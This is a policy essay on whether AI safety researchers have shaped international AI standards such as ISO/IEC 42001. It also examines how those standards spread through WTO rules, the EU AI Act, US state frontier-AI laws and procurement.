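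He named Tony Barrett as an example of what an individual could do. Barrett, a risk researcher, had written guidance with colleagues on AI risks with very severe consequences, hoping to influence the voluntary risk management framework that NIST was then preparing. He later worked with a team at Berkeley on a longer set of practices for identifying, analysing and reducing the risks of general-purpose AI. The team called it a "standards profile", a slightly misleading name because no standards body adopted it by consensus. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, an article from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced the first annual update, which had eight authors. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the team argued that governments should make standards of this kind mandatory. The Berkeley centre behind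 the profile is the one ANSI invited to discuss the new frontier AI project.

The AI Standards Lab also tried to supply the committees with text. Its main publication, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), is a 92-page catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what developers can do about it. All six authors gave the Lab as an affiliation, and at least two of them had another. They put the catalogue in the public domain so that anyone drafting a standard could copy from it. This is a sensible way to help a committee without joining it, since volunteers who meet a few times a year may be glad of text they can use.

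The Lab was still active in mid-2025. Koen Holtman, one of the six, was its standards expert when he helped update Pouget, Holtman and Emborg's (2023) online guide to European AI standards. His co-author on the update, Tekla Emborg, worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It is unclear how many people the Lab employed or whether it still exists.

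James Gealy has gone further inside the committees than anyone else from a safety organisation whose role is publicly known. He leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, an interview from May 2026, he has three roles:

- He edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for large language models. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)
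- He co-edits the European standard on AI risk management.
- He leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications.

An editor maintains the draft and incorporates the committee's decisions. This gives Gealy more say over the wording than someone who submits comments, although the other experts still have to agree. His roles suggest that one motivated person can gain significant influence in a standards body. Before working on AI, he tested and operated spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, so he already had experience with formal safety and quality procedures, which many AI researchers lack.

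There are a few other signs of the safety community's involvement. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the non-profit that had funded Cihon's report, was on the American committee's list in April 2024. That September, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that the government institutes set up to study advanced AI should bring their expertise to the standards bodies. Civil-society groups with broader concerns have also joined, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has a category C liaison with SC 42 and a representative on IEEE's AI committee.

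### Who sits on the European committee

Much of the effort has gone to JTC 21, a committee that did not exist when Cihon wrote. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on harmonised standards for many of its technical details. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they gave the job to JTC 21, their joint committee. Influence there may be worth more than influence at SC 42 because harmonised standards carry legal weight.

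Hallensleben (2025), the committee's chair, said in a November 2025 conference presentation that the committee had about 200 experts from about 25 countries, with more than 1,000 others working at national level. He called this a record. These are his own rounded figures, and they don't show who employs the experts. He did describe some divisions among them, such as those between safety and security specialists, between European and foreign companies, and between firms that build AI and firms that use it.

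CEN and CENELEC did not disclose who the participants were, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article about criticism from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group argued that companies had too much influence, and that consumer groups, trade unions and similar organisations had fewer resources and no vote. In January 2025, a complainant was questioning the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts, according to a European Ombudsman case.

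Academics have also had trouble getting candid accounts on the record. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) studied the Commission's influence on AI standards through documents, conferences and ten research interviews. Most of the people they talked to would speak freely only off the record. They still found that the Commission, the most important customer of the experts drafting the standards, takes an active part in working group discussions, which by its own account is exceptional.

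Some people inside the standards system have tried to make its work easier to follow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on work at JTC 21, SC 42 and other bodies, and a group within JTC 21 checks its contents. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for measures to help specialists contribute. Some funding is also available to individuals. StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21* describes a grant to an expert working on risk management and cybersecurity standards.

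### What stands in the way

An American researcher who wants to work on an SC 42 standard would normally start by joining INCITS. In 2019 its AI committee was open to any US national materially affected by its work. Fees ranged from several hundred to several thousand dollars a year, depending on the member's affiliation. According to INCITS, members can follow the work or comment on drafts in detail, and they may attend SC 42's international meetings. To write the text, the researcher must also be nominated to a working group.

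The nationality rule is awkward for a field where so many people work abroad. A French researcher at a Californian lab would probably have to apply through France, and might know nobody on the committee there. The lab could perhaps send its own staff if it joined INCITS, but the company would have to decide to do so.

In December 2020, SC 42's calendar listed provisional meetings in Paris, Moscow, Salerno, Sydney, Tel Aviv and Vienna over the following three years, about as long as a single standard takes to develop. Following one project in person from start to finish would have required a travel budget and an employer willing to release the participant. The biggest demand is probably on researchers' time. In 2022 Cihon suggested that labs hire dedicated staff to follow the committees and call in a researcher only when needed, perhaps for one meeting.

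Confidentiality makes it hard to tell in advance whether joining a committee is worthwhile. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login, and the American committee restricts access even to its annual report. A safety researcher therefore has to join before finding out what a draft says or whether anyone on the committee would welcome changes. Finished standards also cost money, and a researcher may need to buy several to understand how a new one fits in. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which may eventually make the European ones easier to get, but the ruling does not give access to drafts.

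These obstacles are serious for an academic or a small non-profit. They explain much less about the companies, for which a few thousand dollars and one or two full-time specialists are minor expenses. They also explain little about IEEE, where in 2019 anyone could join a P7000 working group by writing to it and expressing interest. (Its certification programme was different, and took only people from organisations that paid for an advanced corporate membership.)

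A better explanation may be that companies join when they expect to gain something. In February 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sent representatives to a panel with US officials on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the panel mostly discussed protocols that let different companies' systems work together. One of them, the Model Context Protocol, came from Anthropic. In Cihon's terms these are network standards, and he had expected companies to take part in developing such standards without encouragement.

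## Whether expert participation shaped what the standards say

Cihon thought an individual researcher's work on a standards committee could be "quite impactful". Experts write the standards, but the public record rarely shows which expert wrote what. Hardly any safety researchers are known to have worked on SC 42's main texts, and those texts contain little of what he proposed for dangerous research. His claim is still mostly untested. The best test so far is a standard on testing large language models, which James Gealy of SaferAI is editing.

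### What would count as evidence

Editorships are the easiest sign of influence to find, because SC 42 names its editors in its resolutions. In October 2024, the committee reappointed 25 people to edit or co-edit 27 projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Some also had other roles. Adam Leon Smith, from the United Kingdom, was editing two projects and leading the joint group on testing AI, so he probably has more say over SC 42's standards than most of its experts. But the list gives each editor's country, not their employer, and doesn't show what any of them changed.

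An accepted proposal would be stronger evidence, since someone had to think of the project and persuade others to back it. At the same meeting, SC 42 agreed to put six new project proposals to a ballot. Three of the nominated editors came from India and one each from China, Japan and South Korea. The United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four of the six, but all six went ahead. An expert with enough support can therefore get an idea as far as a ballot even when powerful countries dislike it. It is harder to find out whose idea it was. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024), the form for another project that autumn, lists the committee as the proposer.

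The best evidence would be a passage in a finished standard that somebody could trace to one expert's submission. ISO's rules make such tracing very difficult. Outsiders cannot see the working drafts, and countries comment on committee drafts in their own names, so an expert's suggestion may reach the committee as the view of Germany or Japan. The finished text has no named authors. For example, the foreword to a draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), credits only SC 42. The AI Standards Lab made tracing harder still when it put its catalogue of risks in the public domain, because an editor can copy from it without acknowledgement.

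Bibliographies are weak evidence of what shaped a standard, since ISO standards mostly cite one another. ISO/IEC 42001 is SC 42's standard for managing AI. Its Indian edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), is identical to the international text and lists 29 references. Of these, 27 are other ISO or IEC documents, and none is a paper on AI safety. One of the other two is NIST's risk management framework, which Tony Barrett had hoped to influence, but the standard's requirements cite it only for a description of the roles people play around an AI system.

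### What SC 42 published

SC 42 reacts to its members' proposals and does not set its own agenda, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out. By 2024 this had mainly produced shared terms and general guidance, with little about frontier AI. The most relevant documents are these:

| Document | Published | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | 2020 | Technical report | A survey of what makes AI systems trustworthy and what threatens them |
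| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | 2021 | Technical report | Methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Standard | Definitions of AI terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Standard, guidance only | How to manage risks from AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Standard with requirements | How an organisation should run its work on AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Technical report | Functional safety of equipment that uses AI |
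| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Standard, guidance only | How to assess an AI system's effects on people and society |

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the documents in the table, only ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an organisation can meet to earn a certificate. A technical report only provides information, so it contains nothing to comply with.

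The robustness report matters most for Cihon's advice because he had called it the most useful SC 42 project for safety researchers. It describes ways to check whether a neural network keeps working when its inputs change. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) cites this report and a similar one on bias as examples of documents that address performance but often do not set exact numerical thresholds. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the robustness report as further reading for organisations testing their systems. A researcher who followed Cihon's advice in 2019 could have helped write a useful reference work, but it would not have required any lab to do anything. SC 42 has continued the series, and in 2024 Arnault Ioualalen of France was editing a third part.

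The trustworthiness report covers a much wider field, including security, privacy and human control. Setting levels of trustworthiness was outside its scope, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular system is trustworthy enough. The functional safety report is about machines and considers, for instance, how to use AI in a safety function, or how to use a conventional safety function to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. In October 2024 SC 42 also set up formal links with two committees on the safety of machinery. This work is valuable in a factory, but it is less useful when a model works as its developer intended and a user asks it for help with a crime.

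ISO/IEC 42001 adopts the terms in ISO/IEC 22989, so whoever writes those definitions also affects what the requirements in 42001 mean. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 did not define generative AI. A German editor, Wei Wei, was responsible for the amendment that adds a definition. The amendment was still a draft in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots.

ISO/IEC 23894 starts from the idea that AI shares some risks with ordinary software, such as security flaws, and also brings new ones. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, the new risks arise because AI systems learn from data, make decisions on their own and act in the real world. ISO/IEC 42001 lists seven sources of risk, including poor data, faulty hardware and a high level of automation, and refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894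 for details. A model that is dangerous because it is very capable does not fit neatly under any of the seven.

The impact assessment standard comes closer to safety researchers' concerns. The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) includes system failures, reasonably foreseeable misuse and a classification of harms and benefits. A developer could use the standard to consider how criminals might exploit a new model. But it is guidance, so a developer can skip this part without breaking a rule.

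### What became of the two IEEE projects

Cihon also recommended two IEEE projects, P7001 on transparency and P7009 on fail-safe design. In early 2019 he expected the lower-numbered standards in the series to need about another year. IEEE finished the transparency standard (IEEE 7001-2021) in 2021 and the fail-safe standard (IEEE 7009-2024) in 2024. The fail-safe project started in 2017, so it took about seven years, much longer than the four years Cihon gave as the normal maximum for an international standard.

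The transparency standard defines levels from 0 to 5 for how much each group of people can find out about a system. Users and accident investigators, for example, have separate scales because they need different information. Cihon had hoped measures like these could help with monitoring under future agreements on advanced AI. They seem better suited to robots and other finished systems. An inspector who wanted to know what a lab was training would need access to the lab and its computers, and a high transparency score for an earlier product would not provide that.

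The fail-safe standard sets out ways to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails, as the 2017 proposal had promised. Cihon thought these methods might help the standard influence research as well as products. The standard suits vehicles and robots, which can often stop or hand control to a person when something goes wrong. A language model that has already given someone dangerous instructions has no equivalent safe state.

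IEEE prints the names of working group members in its standards, which makes participation easier to establish than at ISO. But the lists don't show who wrote which clause.

### The standards beside the 2019 prototypes

Parts of Cihon's safety checklist now have counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001, but the stricter elements he wanted to add later do not. The table also covers his second prototype, for measuring capabilities.

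| Element | What Cihon proposed | Closest SC 42 text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Record exactly what the system should do before starting research | ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for documenting the requirements for a new system | An organisation can leave the control out if it justifies this |
| Robustness | Record the measures taken to make the system robust | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes methods, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for testing | The organisation chooses the tests and the pass mark |
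| Assurance | Record how researchers will monitor and control the system | ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring, logs and human oversight | Most of this applies once the system is in use |
| Risk tiers | Sort projects by a shared definition of risk, with set precautions for each tier | ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria for acceptable risk | Each organisation writes its own criteria |
| Capability measurement | Measure all advanced systems in the same way | ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42102, which classifies methods and capabilities | The first was a draft in spring 2026, and the second was due in April 2027 |
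| Monitoring | Have an outside body verify compliance, possibly by watching large computing jobs | Auditors certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors check the management system, and nobody watches the computers |

The similarities are not evidence that Cihon influenced the committee. Engineers have long written down requirements before building software, and monitoring a product after release is also common. SC 42 would probably have included both even if he had never published his report.

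His capability prototype has made the least progress. ISO/IEC 42102 will be a taxonomy, which can provide common names for what systems do but cannot measure how well a particular model does it. In 2024 SC 42 delayed its publication by nine months, despite a British objection.

### A developer about to train a dangerous model

ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements and an annex of 38 controls, which are specific measures for dealing with risk. Suppose a lab that wants to be certified to the standard is about to train a much larger model than its last one. Some of its researchers fear that the new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

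Clause 4 first requires the lab to decide which parts of the organisation its management system covers. The lab must put this in writing and take account of relevant outside pressures, including the law. Climate change is the only outside issue that every organisation must consider by name. The lab could include its product teams and leave out the research division that trains the model. ISO and IEC wrote the standard for organisations that provide or use products and services that use AI, so an experimental model that may never go on sale is easy to exclude. Cihon had identified the same gap in the way standards spread.

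Clause 5, on leadership, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and make particular people responsible for the management system. The policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but it does not have to mention weapons or name anyone with the power to stop a training run.

Under Clause 6, the lab next sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and "where applicable" how likely they are. This step leaves the most discretion to the lab. Suppose two labs each estimate a 1% chance per year that someone will use their model in a serious attack. One accepts no more than 0.1%, so it has to deal with the risk. The other accepts up to 5%, so by its own criteria it can go ahead. Both can conform to the standard, unless a law or contract sets a stricter limit.

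Under Clause 6, the lab chooses a treatment for each unacceptable risk and the controls to carry it out. It compares these controls with the 38 in the annex and must justify any it leaves out. Managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. ISO uses "treatment" broadly enough that a lab could, in principle, treat the risk of an attack by buying insurance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) avoids the word because it includes transferring a risk or simply accepting it, neither of which reduces the harm.

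Clause 6 also requires the lab to assess what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies. Help with a biological weapon is clearly foreseeable misuse, since the lab's researchers have foreseen it. An accident during internal testing fits this wording less well. The guidance covers theft of the model before release, listing "model stealing" among the security threats to consider during design.

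Clauses 7 and 8 require the lab to make sure its staff are competent and to repeat its risk assessment when it proposes a significant change, which a much larger model surely is. If it adopts the relevant controls, it documents the model's requirements, data, computing resources and tests. It must also keep event logs at least while the system is in use, but can decide whether to keep them during training.

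The strictest check comes at deployment, when the lab must make sure that the model meets the "appropriate requirements". If the model fails a test before then, the guidance recommends that the lab reconsider the model's intended use and performance requirements, or manage the shortcomings in some other way. The lab does not have to stop training or delete the model.

One control that could help the worried researchers requires a process for reporting concerns at any point in a system's life. The guidance recommends anonymous or confidential reporting, qualified staff with the power to investigate, and protection from reprisals.

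Under Clauses 9 and 10, the lab audits itself, its senior managers review the results, and it corrects any failure to follow the standard or its own rules. An outside certifier checks that the lab does this. If the lab has properly assessed the weapons risk by its own criteria, the certifier has no separate limit on acceptable danger to apply.

Cihon's safety standard would have required the lab to complete his checklist before training began. In the fuller version, a shared definition would probably have put this project in a high-risk tier, whatever the lab's managers thought of it, and the lab would have had to take the precautions for that tier. An outside body could have checked that the training run matched the plan, perhaps by monitoring the lab's use of computing hardware.

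Cihon's standard had a stricter structure than ISO/IEC 42001, but he did not specify the tiers or the precautions, which were its most important parts.

### Whether checking procedure is enough

ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than paperwork, despite the usual criticism, since the lab in the example has to do a good deal of actual work. But critics are right that certification does not show whether an organisation's AI is safe. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes an extra layer of assessment for AI that controls physical equipment, makes clear that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) adds that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's reach as "flat" and "shallow" across eight stages, from the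 source data to the actions an AI agent takes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises a further objection, arguing that ISO's general definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", centres on the provider's own goals and exposures. This is only partly true of ISO/IEC 42001, whose definition omits "on objectives" and which requires organisations to consider harm to individuals and societies. But it also directs them to look for risks that help or hinder the AI objectives they set themselves. JTC 21 is preparing a separate standard, prEN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything the AI Act requires of a quality management system.

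Defenders of the standard can reply that auditors can check procedures across very different organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and its examples include health, defence, finance and transport. No single test would suit a hospital's diagnostic software, a bank's credit model and a chatbot, but an auditor can ask each organisation who is responsible for its system, what risks it found and what it did about them. Schiff agrees that process standards are often easier to verify, but warns that organisations may comply superficially. Auditors may struggle to check standards that set a required result, and companies can game the measure.

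This is a good defence of a general standard, but a less convincing reason for having nothing stricter for the few developers who train the most capable models. Cihon's safety prototype was also a process standard, so the choice is not simply between checking procedures and testing systems. A process standard can make companies follow a limit on danger that others have set, or it can let each company decide how much danger is acceptable, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Functional safety standards show that process standards can use shared risk tiers, although engineers had much more experience of machines failing than anyone has of advanced AI.

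CSET and another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, held workshops in late 2022 on how other industries had developed standards. They concluded that standards bodies should meet twice a year to coordinate and to discuss whether their standards were effective, and that the rigour of testing should depend on the risk, with new tests as systems change. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to evaluate its own management system. These evaluations are useful but cannot show whether certified organisations as a group build safer AI.

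### Projects on general-purpose models

SC 42's newer projects deal more directly with the AI most people now use. The most advanced of those with a known sponsor is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. Singapore proposed it, and the committee considered it at a meeting there in April 2026. The standard would make test results easier to reproduce and compare between organisations and countries, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that it builds on several of Singapore's projects, including the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing language-model applications.

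This is the clearest case of influence on an SC 42 text. The text's origins are public, and its editor, Gealy, comes from an AI safety organisation. The case supports a modified version of Cihon's claim, in which an expert has more influence when a government has already done the groundwork and wants the project to succeed. Gealy's own effect on the text will be hard to judge even after publication, unless he or his colleagues describe it. The standard's announced purpose is also narrow. Comparable tests would help a regulator or a lab decide whether a model is too dangerous, but someone else would have to set the threshold.

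Another proposal, ISO/IEC 26200, has had more trouble. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025) is very broad, covering tests, bias, risk management and responsible deployment. The ballot on starting the project had closed by 9 December 2025. By 27 January 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) listed the project as a preliminary item, an earlier stage, which suggests that the voting countries did not approve it as it stood. It is unclear who proposed it. Its scope excludes proprietary language models, and so most of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

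China is leading a joint proposal with several other countries for a guide to dealing with the risks of generative AI. In November 2026, a Chinese official described it as the first international standard proposal on governing such systems, according to *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster 央视新闻. The proposal covers deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns. These problems are serious, but they are quite different from the feared scenarios of a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

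Gealy's preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications may come closer to addressing that fear. It is only preparatory, though, and SC 42's members would still have to vote to start writing a standard. The American committee's framework for frontier AI risks is more specific, but it is a national project.

Leading developers have begun to ask for something like Cihon's second prototype. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared incident-reporting procedures as part of a system of national and international standards for frontier AI. Seven years earlier, Cihon had said that a measurement standard would have to wait for the underlying research, which OpenAI is among the companies best placed to do.

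## Whether standards spread safety practice across the world

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, but it could still do some good if many careless companies adopted it. Cihon wrote in 2019 that trade law, national law, purchasing by governments and large companies, and certification could spread AI standards around the world.

Certification has the clearest record so far, and Amazon and Anthropic are among the companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The EU gave standards a central place in its AI law, then postponed part of the law, partly because the standards were late. Three US states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to explain how they use standards, but the laws don't name any specific ones. Most of the evidence that bears on whether certified companies behave more safely comes from environmental management.

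### Trade law

Countries can use product rules to keep out foreign goods, for example by requiring a test that only local laboratories offer. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT agreement) limits this by requiring a country that regulates a product to use the relevant international standard, if an effective and appropriate one exists. As Cihon explained, the country can write the standard into a compulsory regulation or adopt it as a voluntary national standard. The duty also covers existing regulations, so a new international standard can expose an old law to challenge.

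Suppose a country makes talking AI toys pass a safety test that its own regulator designed, and ISO later publishes a test for the same purpose. A country that exports toys could object at the WTO and eventually bring a formal dispute. The regulator would then have to adopt ISO's test or show that the test was unsuitable.

This could hurt safety as well as help it. If ISO's test were the weaker one, the regulator would have to justify being stricter. A poor international standard might therefore be worse than none, which gives safety researchers a reason to watch the committees even if they expect little good from them.

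The agreement leaves countries a good deal of freedom. It doesn't oblige them to regulate anything, so a country with no rules on chatbots can ignore ISO's standards for them. It also has a clause for "urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security", which Cihon read as permission to depart from international standards. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking or weapons could plausibly try to use this clause. Any government that does so must notify the WTO immediately and give its reasons.

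It is also unclear how much AI the agreement covers. It applies to products and their related processes. That clearly includes an AI system inside a car or a toy, but companies sell access to most of the leading models over the internet. Cihon cited two legal scholars who disagreed about such cases. Alberto Oddenino argued that the agreement could apply to cybersecurity standards, since countries had already discussed them in the WTO's TBT committee. Sam Fleuter argued that digital products count as services, which would put them outside the agreement. If Fleuter is right, trade law does little to spread standards for the systems that worry safety researchers most. The agreement may also not cover ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard deals with how an organisation manages its work on AI, which may be too far removed from any particular product.

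Disputes under the agreement are rare. Cihon, citing a 2015 WTO brochure, reports about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns raised by other countries and six disputes. Few disputes had ended successfully. These numbers could understate the agreement's influence, because governments may change a rule after a complaint to avoid a dispute.

The closest precedent for AI is discouraging. Observers had long argued that China's national standards for cloud computing, industrial software and big data differed from international ones to support Chinese companies. By 2019 no country had challenged these differences under WTO rules. It is unclear whether any government has invoked an AI standard at the WTO since. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word as a national standard, which WTO rules encourage, but it could easily have done so without them.

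IEEE's standards are less certain than ISO's to count as international standards under the WTO agreement, which doesn't define which organisations are international standards bodies. IEEE declared in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for such bodies, but by 2019 nobody had tested the claim.

### European law and its late standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. For example, software that screens job applicants must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A standard can turn that requirement into specific measurements and tests, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply.

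For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, a provider that applies the harmonised standards in full can assess its own system. If there are no harmonised standards, an outside body must assess the system, which adds cost and time.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. JTC 21, the European committee responsible, missed that deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, citing the lack of standards as a main reason. The amendment that followed in 2026 moved the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

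Cihon expected laws to give standards force, and the AI Act was designed to do that. But he did not discuss what happens when a law depends on a standard that isn't ready. Committees usually take three or four years to produce a standard, which was too slow for the date the legislature had already set. This helped to delay legal protections for job applicants and borrowers.

If the standards bodies are late or produce something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and companies that follow them also get a presumption of compliance. This could be faster, but the rules would come from one government and lack the international backing that Cihon valued.

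Once the European standards apply, multinationals may follow them elsewhere, as Cihon predicted for any large market. That would spread European standards rather than international ones. A company selling in Europe may care more about JTC 21's own quality management standard than about ISO/IEC 42001. Neither is the main source of detail on the most capable general-purpose models, for which the EU has a separate code of practice.

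### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of frontier AI. The laws' main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

All three laws mention international standards. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the Californian law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly version of that law's final text, uses almost the same wording. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison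 Foerster, describes a similar duty in Illinois from January 2028.

| Law | What the developer must publish about standards | What makes it keep its word |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" incorporating them | A duty to comply with its own framework and a ban on materially false statements about it |
| New York RAISE Act | A framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" incorporating them | Similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
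| Illinois SB 315 | A framework that covers how it approaches incorporating them | A duty to comply, and an annual independent audit |

None of these passages names a standard or sets a minimum number to adopt. A developer in California could describe its approach by publishing an honest explanation of why it finds the existing standards unsuitable. New York's requirement for detail makes a one-line answer harder to defend.

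All three states require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises in its framework to follow a voluntary standard is legally bound to do so, even if no legislature chose that standard. Suppose a company writes that it will manage every frontier model according to ISO/IEC 42001. Breaking that promise could lead to a fine in New York, and in Illinois an auditor would check every year whether the company was keeping it.

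This gives the company's lawyers a good reason to promise as little as possible. A vague framework is much harder to break than one that commits the company to 38 particular controls. Publication pushes the other way, because customers, journalists and regulators can see which developers promise least. It is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the New York law takes effect only in January 2027. The law also gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which might eventually set more specific requirements.

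California also refers to standards when it decides which companies the law should cover. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" to reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". The department must consider any thresholds in international standards for managing catastrophic risk. A definition in federal law or regulation would carry more weight, because the department must align with it as far as the Californian law's purposes allow.

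The Californian and New York laws have a provision similar to the European presumption of compliance, but it applies only to federal documents. If the state approves a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting serious incidents, a developer can follow it instead of the state's own reporting rules. A developer could not use an ISO standard on incident reporting in this way unless a federal agency put the standard into such a document.

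These laws go further in one respect than Cihon expected of the forces he described. In California and New York, a developer's framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, even if it never sells them. A standard adopted in the framework could therefore apply to work that no customer would ask about.

The Illinois audit may create demand for a standard on auditing AI safety. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance with the law. The first audits are due from January 2028. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. Financial auditors have well-established rules for deciding how much evidence is enough, but auditors of frontier model safety have much less guidance. A committee that wrote a good auditing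 standard before 2028 might have more effect on frontier developers than one that wrote another general guide to AI risk.

### Purchasing and contracts

Governments that use their purchasing power to spread standards aren't entirely free to choose which ones. Public buyers in EU countries must use European or international standards where these exist, according to Cihon. An optional WTO agreement encourages countries that join it to do the same. Like the TBT agreement, these rules apply only once a government decides to set a requirement, so a city buying a chatbot may still choose not to ask how its supplier manages AI risks.

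Buyers can also adapt a standard to the job. The US Department of Defense uses ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an international standard on systems engineering, and tells project managers to tailor its requirements to each project, which can mean removing criteria and assessments that don't apply. Tailoring is sensible, because a small software update doesn't need the same paperwork as a new aircraft. But it means that two contractors working to the same standard may have quite different obligations. The same could happen with an AI standard, and a manager short of time might remove the requirements that take longest.

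In its 2018 AI strategy, the department said it wanted contractors to use standardised processes for data, testing and cybersecurity when they built prototypes. Cihon took this as a sign that the department would continue to rely on standards as it bought more AI. Governments also apply standards to themselves. Some military bases and municipalities in the United States and Europe have adopted ISO 14001, the environmental standard.

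Sellers' behaviour suggests that some private customers value ISO/IEC 42001 certification. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advertises its certificate to assure customers that it takes responsible AI seriously. A company would be unlikely to pay for regular audits and announce the results if it thought no customer cared. This is weaker evidence of demand than a contract that requires certification, because a certificate can help win business without being a condition of it.

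The certificate covers four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers
- Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text

Amazon sells all four, as one would expect from Cihon's argument, since customers ask about what they buy. The announcement does not mention the research and training behind Amazon's own models. A business that builds an application on Bedrock also can't treat Amazon's certificate as proof that the application is well managed.

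### What a certificate tells a buyer

Two years after his report on standards, Cihon, by then at the software company GitHub, returned to the question of how outsiders could know what AI companies were doing. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applied research on older certification schemes to AI.

The argument starts from the fact that a seller knows more than a buyer. A buyer has to identify good suppliers before the purchase and check afterwards that the chosen one is keeping its promises. Both are difficult with AI, because the systems are complex and most users lack the data and expertise to examine them.

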